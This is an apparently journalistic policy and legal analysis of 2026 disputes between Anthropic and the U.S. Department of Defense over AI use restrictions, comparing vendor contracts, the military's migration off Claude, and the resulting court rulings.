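OpenAI also said that the Department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. If so, OpenAI's deal was narrower in this respect than Anthropic's offer, which had included some NSA work. But the exclusion isn't in the contract language OpenAI quoted. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract at all, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence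 work, such as work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that critics could not distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts and also believe that Anthropic's contractual restrictions would have held. Mulligan is right that a government acting in bad faith could ignore either contract. But the wording matters when a government acts in good faith and reads its obligations narrowly, as most parties to a contract do. A flat ban on fully autonomous weapons leaves its lawyers much less room for interpretation than a ban that depends on whether policy requires human control. Boaz Barak, another OpenAI employee, wrote that the company was not looking for loopholes but conceded that "the devil is in the details".

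### Cloud, classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI argued that it would keep technical control as well as relying on contract wording, while other developers had weakened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This argument has some merit. The California court found that Anthropic had little ability to check compliance with its strong ban, whereas OpenAI said it could check compliance with the weaker bans it accepted. Axios's sources disagreed about Anthropic, with one saying it had enough visibility and another skeptical.

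OpenAI's main safeguard against autonomous weapons is to run the model only on cloud servers, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, so the deal could not permit one. This would rule out a drone that has to keep choosing targets after an enemy jams its radio link. The Decoder objected that a drone could get its targeting decisions from an OpenAI model over a connection, with no person involved. The objection seems correct, because a weapon is fully autonomous if no human makes the decision, wherever the computer is.

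OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers that screen how people use the model. The company said it keeps "full discretion" over the stack and can update the classifiers, and that this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. In theory, this could be the strongest protection in any of the deals, because OpenAI could block a use without first proving it illegal. In practice, the protection depends on whether such safeguards work on classified networks. The published text also doesn't settle what happens if the stack blocks something the Department considers lawful, since OpenAI could cite its discretion and the Department could cite the phrase "all lawful purposes".

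OpenAI also promised that its engineers with security clearances would help the government and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". It did not claim that its staff would approve individual uses, though "in the loop" normally describes a person who must approve an action before it happens. Staff might notice and report a misuse if they work where it happens.

OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". To do so, it would have to show that the government had breached clauses that mostly match the law, and the government has its own lawyers and would know far more of the facts.

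The Department may have been willing to give other developers much the same terms. Jeremy Lewin, a senior official responsible for foreign assistance, wrote on X that OpenAI and xAI had both accepted contracts that cite existing legal authorities and include "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, Lewin called this the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the deal, and it asked the Department to offer the same terms to every developer. Even if Lewin is right, the offer Anthropic rejected came before the March 2 wording on purchased data. In a leaked memo that The Decoder quoted, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's contract as "80% safety theater".

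### The documents The Intercept obtained

The best independent check on these accounts came in September. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. They consist of the July 2025 contracts with all four developers and some later amendments, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI's is the only classified-network contract among them, and The Intercept was still waiting for the others.

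Under the 2025 contracts, the Department could brief the companies on operational missions, and the companies would advise on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own models and join tabletop exercises. All four companies, including Anthropic, agreed to help refine models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thought this cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. However, the term "autonomous systems" also covers much that is not a weapon.

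One of the OpenAI papers, an updated contract numbered P00003, attracted more attention. It lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company must test and refine. The definition covers models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government both signed a separate page on February 6 indicating that they agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

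According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), when its reporters asked whether this was the final text, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation because the Department needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon aide suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days afterward, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

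OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had never agreed to such language, and that the Department removed the clause from a draft after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That is a narrower claim, because the phrase could have appeared in an earlier contract that had since been replaced.

The denials may well be true, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of those it received is marked as a draft, and neither OpenAI nor the Department has produced the correct version. The Intercept has disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's explanation does confirm that the Department asked for models that rarely refuse.

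How alarming the clause is depends on what "minimal" meant. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize targets for airstrikes, which would be inconvenient for any military, so a model with fewer refusals could still have limits. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". OpenAI wrote on February 28 that it would not supply "guardrails off" models. The February 27 version of the contract could settle the question, but the government blacked out everything under the same heading on Mission Models.

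The government also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of that version, which may explain how far OpenAI controls its safety stack. The unredacted parts of the contract provide for OpenAI engineers to help personnel use the system in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The Intercept found no oversight section in the xAI or Google documents, but this is weak evidence about their current terms because the release did not include their classified contracts.

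### Google and the companies announced on May 1

Google hasn't published its contract, so the known wording comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, as relayed by other publications. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "shall not". The oversight condition could also apply to both uses, which would permit mass surveillance if a person supervised it.

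The same contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires Google to help modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request, as Tom's Hardware also reported. OpenAI, by contrast, claims full discretion over the equivalent controls. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told followers that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google's spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

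Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. As Fortune (2026) observed, Google could also argue that its competitors had accepted the same language and that refusing carried legal and business risks. Yet Google left a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm program around the same time. A developer that gives up any say over how the customer uses its general model can still limit what it helps build by choosing its projects.

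Much less has been reported about the remaining companies. Fortune wrote that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's, and The Decoder could only presume that the whole group had accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's agreement centers on its open Nemotron models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply the computing systems that run models. The Next Web read "lawful operational use" as a deliberate replacement for Anthropic's restrictions, broad enough to cover help with targeting.

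### The deals compared

The table includes the terms that Anthropic insisted on, for comparison. "Unknown" means that neither the parties nor the press have disclosed the point.

| Developer | What the terms bar | Who decides whether a use is barred | Can the developer see the use? | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused by the Department) | Mass domestic surveillance; fully autonomous weapons | Disputed | No, according to the California court | Nothing technical once the Department has deployed the model |
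| OpenAI | Intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased data (March 2 wording); directing weapons or making high-stakes decisions where law or policy requires a human | Unclear: the tests refer to law and policy, OpenAI claims discretion over its filters, and the oversight section is blacked out | Yes, by its own account, through classifiers and cleared staff | Block the use with its filters; terminate the contract |
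| Google | Nothing firm: the system "should not be used" for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | The government; Google has no veto | Unknown | Unknown; it must help adjust filters on request |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Nothing known beyond the law | Unknown, presumably the government | Unknown | Unknown; Lewin mentioned agreed "safety mechanisms" |
| Nvidia | Nothing known beyond the law | Unknown | Probably not, if the Department runs the open models itself | Probably very little |
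| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Reflection | Nothing known beyond the law | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unrestricted" fairly describes Google's deal, if The Information's account is accurate. The contract mentions both of Anthropic's concerns, but Google has no veto and must help change the filters that might have given it one in practice. The word probably fits xAI's deal too, although nobody has explained what the safety mechanisms in its contract are. Nvidia's contract may hardly matter, because its models are open-weight. The Department has disclosed only the standard in its deals with Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, so those deals may or may not contain real limits.

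OpenAI's agreement restricts the Department in ways the law does not, at least as the company describes it. The Department must use the model only through OpenAI's cloud, let OpenAI filter its requests, keep the NSA off the service and forgo purchased data about Americans. The contract's wording on autonomous weapons adds almost nothing to existing policy, so the protection there comes from the cloud requirement and the filters.

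The Department rejected Anthropic's restrictions but accepted some limits from OpenAI after the company had agreed to "all lawful purposes". Several of these limits are conditions on how OpenAI delivers its service, which officials may have found easier to accept than a vendor's list of forbidden missions. How much the limits matter depends largely on whether the Department can order OpenAI to change its filters, as it reportedly can with Google.

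## How the Pentagon replaced the restricted model

Hegseth gave the Department six months to stop using Claude, and it took a little over seven. He announced the phase-out on February 27, 2026, and a Pentagon official said on October 5 that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products. During those months, the military used Claude in a war, and some of its staff tried to delay the change.

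### What the Department had to replace

In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced they would offer Claude to intelligence and defense agencies in an Amazon environment approved for secret data. Palantir boasted at the time of being the first partner to bring Claude models into classified systems, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of BBC reporting. In February 2026 a senior official conceded to Axios that Anthropic's rivals were "just behind" and said any break with the company would require "an orderly replacement".

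The hardest system to switch to a new model was Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI program. Maven combines data from many sources, identifies points of military interest and speeds up intelligence analysis and targeting. In early March, Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build some of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks). Instructions tuned to one model often work less well on another, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven as well as connect a new model. Reuters could not establish how long that would take.

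Palantir had good reason to do the work, since its Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion, at least five times the ceiling on Anthropic's award. A few days after the break, its chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that Silicon Valley companies that "screw the military" risked having their technology nationalized. On March 12, he said that Palantir's products were still integrated with Anthropic but would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

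### Seven months of migration

Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth told contractors to end all business with Anthropic immediately, but allowed six months for Anthropic to hand its services over to another provider. The six months began the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so the Department entered the war still using a product it had just called a security risk. One expert told Reuters that this was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued Claude, but it may only mean that the Pentagon did not want to change intelligence software in the first week of a war.

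On March 17 Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, estimated that the Department would need over a month even to begin moving its Iran operations off Anthropic's products. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) also quoted him as saying the Department was pursuing multiple models. Some units could move faster. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that by March 20 the Marine Corps had ruled out using Claude in Maven.

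Many of the people carrying out the order disliked it. Staff and contractors told Reuters in March that they considered Claude better than the alternatives. Some were "slow-rolling" its replacement because they were still building workflows with it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between committing to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. The phase-out might have stalled if enough people had bet on a settlement, but they had careers to think about, as one official pointed out, and no settlement came.

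Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June, a month after announcing its agreements with the other developers, the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. The deadline passed at the end of August. On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) described the figure as a share of the classified AI workload. That share could be measured in systems, users or queries, and the last tenth may have contained the most difficult cases.

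The accounts conflict over Maven. Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". According to Genbeta, the BBC's sources, former Defense officials and contractors who were mostly anonymous, said that the military was using Claude until late September for research, analysis, intelligence collection and operations against Iran, and that Claude was still in Maven after the August deadline.

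Both accounts could be true. Palantir may have made ChatGPT or Grok the usual choice in Maven over the summer while leaving Claude connected for workflows that nobody had rebuilt. Michael would call that "transitioned", though a contractor who still saw Claude on the menu would disagree. There are also reasons to doubt both sides, since Michael was defending the Department's treatment of Anthropic while the case was in court, and former officials may have had old information. On either account, the Department was still using Claude for some classified work in September, and nobody has explained why the last part of the transition took more than a month longer than Hegseth had allowed.

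### What the military lost

Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security and had helped the military adopt chatbots, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The whole migration took about seven. The Department may have hurried the certification, or it may have been easier to put a new model into platforms it had already approved. Saunders's estimate was for replacing a complete system, which is a bigger job than changing the model inside one.

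The Pentagon lost some capabilities immediately. An official said that staff were using Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand, which Claude had done before. Software developers lost Claude Code, and others expected to lose agents they had built to sift through data. One IT contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. But these reports date from the first three weeks, when most of the replacements had not arrived on classified networks, so they are poor evidence of how well the new models worked once installed.

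By September, Michael was describing the change as an improvement. He said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael ran the replacement, so he had a reason to present it as a success. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. The Department probably stopped installing new versions of Claude after February, in which case its users would have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with an old Claude.

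Another official gave Vincent a much less favorable account. This official pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. Most of that difference has little to do with whose model the government chose. The official complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other software, build agents or use the model inside an email inbox. Claude with the same limits would have been frustrating too. The phase-out also took nothing away from people who used only GenAI.mil, because the talks about adding Claude to that platform had failed.

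No one seems to have published a test of the old and new models on the same military tasks, or a total cost for the migration. The $1 billion figure for Palantir's contracts is the value of its business, not the price of changing models. By completing the switch, the Department proved that it was willing to bear the cost, whatever it was. It may never have calculated that cost, given that Hegseth announced the break three days after his ultimatum.

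The dates suggest how long a lead in quality can protect a vendor. In February an official conceded that Claude's rivals were behind, and in September Michael said that users preferred one of them. Even if he exaggerated, Claude's lead was no longer large enough for officials to concede it in public. A restriction that depended on that lead would have been hard to maintain within a year, even without Hegseth's order.

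### Several models at once

Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. If the Department had depended on Gemini and it had fallen behind, he said, troops would have been stuck with a worse tool. He wanted several models available at once because the leading model changes "every month", or perhaps every week.

This policy is sensible for a buyer with no interest in use restrictions, but it makes a later restriction much harder to defend. In the earlier example, unrestricted terms were worth 100 to the buyer, and a switching cost of 80 provided most of the restriction's protection. If the buyer has already certified three other models, connected them to its systems and trained its staff on them, switching might cost only 10, and the vendor would need a lead worth more than 90. It would also need to keep that lead, but if four vendors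 are equally likely to be ahead at any time, each is behind three quarters of the time.

Having several working models also makes the threat to switch more credible. In February the Department was threatening a switch that would take months and disrupt a war. A department with several working models can move a task in days, and can start with the tasks that the vendor restricts.

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose designing military systems so that one AI model can always be replaced with another. They worry that a supplier gains control over military decisions when it builds refusals into a model, changes the model in an update or is able to withdraw it. They recommend a state-owned software layer between the models and their users. This layer would convert each model's output into a common format, assign tasks to models, keep the logs and require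 human approval before any consequential action. They also want procurement officials to ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu did not test it. A common format would solve only part of Palantir's problem, because prompts and agents would still need adjusting for each model. The Pentagon has also left private companies in control of much of the layer. In March it reportedly made Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). The Department thus came to depend less on any one model and more on Palantir, which connects them. Given Karp's views, Palantir seems unlikely to use its position to demand limits on military use.

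When the buyer uses models from more developers, each developer does have less to lose by keeping its restrictions. If its rivals have already accepted unrestricted terms, a developer that refuses them loses only its own share of the work. In the earlier two-seller game, that share was half of a contract worth 8, or 4. With eight equal sellers, it would be an eighth, or 1. Refusals could therefore become more common, though each would matter less to the buyer.

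The policy works least well where one model can do something no other can. The Department's own intelligence agencies seem to have run into this problem with Anthropic's Mythos models, which are known for their cyber capabilities.

### The NSA and civilian agencies

According to press reports in April, the NSA was using Mythos, although it belongs to the same Department that was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the California court later cited the government's use of Mythos as a reason to doubt that its security concerns were sincere. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). The October 5 statement should cover the NSA if the official meant the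 whole Department, but he may have meant only the military systems in the phase-out.

If Anthropic's usual restrictions applied to that work, the NSA is the clearest case of a government customer accepting use restrictions to get a capable model. But this is modest evidence that the restrictions can survive. Anthropic does not forbid finding weaknesses in software, so the agency could have accepted the restrictions without giving up anything it wanted from Mythos.

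Trump's order of February 27 also covered civilian agencies until the California court suspended it in March. After that, the White House gave agencies little guidance on what they could buy. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) found in June that agencies were clamoring for the new model, Mythos, while the White House stayed silent. Some went ahead with other Anthropic products. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July. The Department of Energy first bought Claude in 2024, and its top technology official said recently that "everybody wants" it.

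Members of the administration publicly contradicted each other. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". Michael replied on social media the next day that the company was still a designated supply chain risk at the Department and in the defense industry. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the situation was contradictory.

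Anthropic kept some of its civilian business without dropping the two restrictions, but it is easy to sell restricted software to customers that don't need the prohibited uses. The FCC, for example, regulates telecommunications and does not build autonomous weapons. A real test of the surveillance restriction would be a civilian agency that investigates people inside the United States. The FCC's orders and the Energy Department's enthusiasm are little help in predicting how such an agency would respond.

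The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for agencies across the government, proposed a lawful-use clause that would bring a standard like the Pentagon's into civilian AI contracts. It revised the draft after industry complaints and took comments on the new version until August 3. The objections that followed were mostly about matters other than lawful use. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticized the draft's possible exclusion of open-source AI and its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

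GSA issued the clause around October 1 as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from the standing acquisition regulations before completing formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that officials could use the clause immediately and that it incorporated some of the public comments. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave its effective date as October 19.

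How much the clause matters for use restrictions depends on whether GSA's revisions kept the lawful-use wording intact. If they did, a developer can no longer lose the Pentagon as a customer and keep selling to everyone else on its own terms. It would have to choose between its restrictions and the sale at each new civilian contract, even when the customer never wanted the forbidden uses. Losing all of that business would hurt a developer much more than losing one military customer. If GSA removed or softened the wording, the civilian market is still where a restricted vendor can most easily survive.

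### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

The Pentagon had lost an AI supplier on the same program once before over military use. In 2018, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, which grew into today's system. Palantir took over the work, added Claude six years later, and had to remove it in 2026.

The Pentagon replaced both Google and Anthropic, and the program continued in both cases. Google had objected to the work itself, so the Pentagon needed a new supplier whatever terms it offered. Anthropic wanted to keep working on nearly everything and asked for two exceptions. Google's departure did not start a wider boycott. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* and found that the industry considered the Pentagon an attractive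 customer. Bowne placed contract law and procurement rules among the biggest obstacles to working with it.

Google also dropped its limits. After the Maven protests, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed those pledges in February 2025. It still turns down particular projects, but by June 2026 it had accepted the lawful-use standard and the Pentagon was testing its models as replacements for Claude.

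## What refusing cost Anthropic and what it gained

By refusing the government's terms, Anthropic could expect to lose a two-year award worth up to $200 million, plus whatever it earned when contractors such as Palantir supplied Claude to the military. The government also tried to cut Anthropic off from customers who had nothing to do with surveillance or weapons, which threatened to cost it far more than the contract. Anthropic's lawsuits were mainly about this added penalty, since it had always accepted that the Department could buy from someone else.

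### The emails and the threats

The emails Amodei and Michael exchanged during the negotiation run from December 4 to March 4 and became public through the court record around June 30, 2026. They are much calmer than either side's public posts. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, read them as an argument about who decides how the military uses AI, not about access to Claude.

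On January 15, Amodei detailed Anthropic's proposed guardrails. He wrote that they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the Department's ability to run its own operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Both men complained about press coverage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no mention in the record of a possible supply chain risk before the talks became public.

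Hegseth made the threats at the meeting on February 24, according to a declaration by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, that the government did not dispute. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then said that if the company did not accept all lawful uses by the deadline, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Department might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats imply contradictory views of Claude, as too dangerous to keep and too valuable to lose, but either would make refusing worse for Anthropic.

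Trump posted his order to all federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a day after Amodei's public refusal and just over an hour before the deadline. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that nobody who does business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

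Michael kept negotiating after Hegseth announced that the Department's decision was final. On March 2 he completed a four-page memorandum that described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable security threat. On March 4 he sent Amodei new contract language, thanked him for being fast and wrote that he was "running out of time". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought it plausible that the Department would have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing Anthropic. If so, a developer that refuses should expect the buyer to keep negotiating even after calling its decision final.

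### Four measures and two statutes

The government took four measures against Anthropic, and they reached very different groups of people.

| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it bound | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | A presidential order, posted on social media | Every federal agency | Lin blocked it in March and permanently in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, February 27 | None, as the government later conceded | Every company that does business with the military, in all its dealings with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
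| First designation, March 3 | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers and subcontractors for the Department's national security systems | Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
| Second designation, March 3 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Department, and contractors working on defense contracts | The D.C. Circuit upheld it in September |

Congress passed what became Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons, when there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain this to Congress. The law does not let the secretary exclude a company from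 other agencies or forbid contractors to deal with it on unrelated work.

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, so it is easier to apply to an American company with no hostile purpose. Hegseth determined under this law that buying AI goods or services from Anthropic presented such a risk, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). As a result, contractors may not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

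Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company that receives notice under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to litigate in two courts at once, and it filed in both on March 9. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the Department chose this rarely used statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

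### What the California court struck down

Lin's March 26 injunction restored the situation before Trump's post, so the Department was still free to stop using Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

Lin's final ruling, on August 27, rests mainly on the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. On motive, Lin cited the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this, partly because Anthropic had received a Top Secret clearance and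 consistent praise during two years of work under the same restrictions.

Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates. If an agency ends a contract, a court weighs the contractor's right to speak against the agency's practical needs. Lin held that this lenient test did not apply, because ordering other companies not to trade with Anthropic went far beyond a customer's decision. She added that the government would have failed it anyway, since banning Claude at agencies with no national security role did nothing to protect military systems.

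Lin also found that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labeling it an adversary and barring it from competing for contracts. A hearing might have made a difference, because Michael's memorandum relied on a fear that Anthropic could easily have dispelled, that it could disable Claude mid-operation. By the summer the government had dropped that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic.

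The ruling's reading of the statute matters most for use restrictions in general. Michael had argued that restrictive contract terms alone were enough to make a company a supply chain risk. Lin held that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage and that a vendor does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. She also found procedural faults. The Department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company.

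Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a separate order made the relief permanent and again left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers.

### What the appeals court upheld

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the May 19 hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's decision.

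Katsas and Rao formed the majority on September 25. Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk the statute covers. He cited refusals Anthropic had trained into the model and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. In his view, weighing that danger against others was up to the president and the secretary.

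The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because the company favored more regulation of AI. The majority also thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Both courts worked largely from the same memorandum by Michael. Lin concluded that Michael's complaints about the press revealed the real motive, while Katsas and Rao thought the motive was the contract.

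Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She wrote that the law's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Henderson seems to have the better argument about the law's purpose. The wording supports the majority more, because "any person" and "manipulate" are broad, although calling a published restriction manipulation stretches the term somewhat.

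Anthropic petitioned on October 13 for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had given "the Secretary (and others)" almost unlimited power over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The phrase "and others" matters because the 2018 law gives the same power to the heads of other executive agencies. The petition was still pending on November 20, and Morse predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the full court is willing to step in, but they don't show how often it declines to.

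### What the next developer can expect

A government may stop buying from a developer that refuses its terms. Lin said so in both of her rulings, and the appeals court gave the Department more power. The one limit concerns the government's motive. Lin considered it settled that ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, though the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked.

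For now, the Department may also exclude Anthropic from all defense contracts, including as a subcontractor. This goes beyond losing the Department as a customer, because it also binds companies that were happy with Anthropic's terms. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Contractors that cannot easily separate their defense work from their other work may do so, and Anthropic would then lose much of the business that Hegseth had no authority to forbid.

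The government cannot openly order such a boycott. It conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to tell contractors to end unrelated dealings with Anthropic, and it did not defend that order in court. But Lin noted that the Department has wide discretion over which contractors it hires, so it could enforce the same policy by quietly declining to sign with Anthropic's customers. Much of her ruling depended on what Trump, Hegseth and Michael had put in writing. A future secretary who said less in public and prepared a better record could do many of the same things, and a developer would find it much harder to prove retaliation.

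The biggest unsettled question is whether a use restriction is itself a security risk. Lin said no under one statute, and the D.C. Circuit effectively said yes under another. If the appeals court's view stands, it is hard to see why it should apply only to Anthropic. OpenAI claims full discretion over filters that screen requests on its own cloud servers, so it may be able to stop a military user's task in real time, which Anthropic cannot do. By Katsas's reasoning, that looks at least as dangerous to an operation. Whether the Department acts would depend on how far the secretary trusts the company, which is hard for companies to plan around. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, called the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

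The courts also disagree about speech. Lin treated Anthropic's explanations of its limits, both in public and in private emails, as protected speech on a matter of public concern. The D.C. Circuit treated the episode as a disagreement over a contract term. A developer that refuses publicly has a strong retaliation claim before Lin but a weak one in the D.C. Circuit. The government can still appeal Lin's judgment to the Ninth Circuit, and the Supreme Court might take the question if the two appeals courts disagreed.

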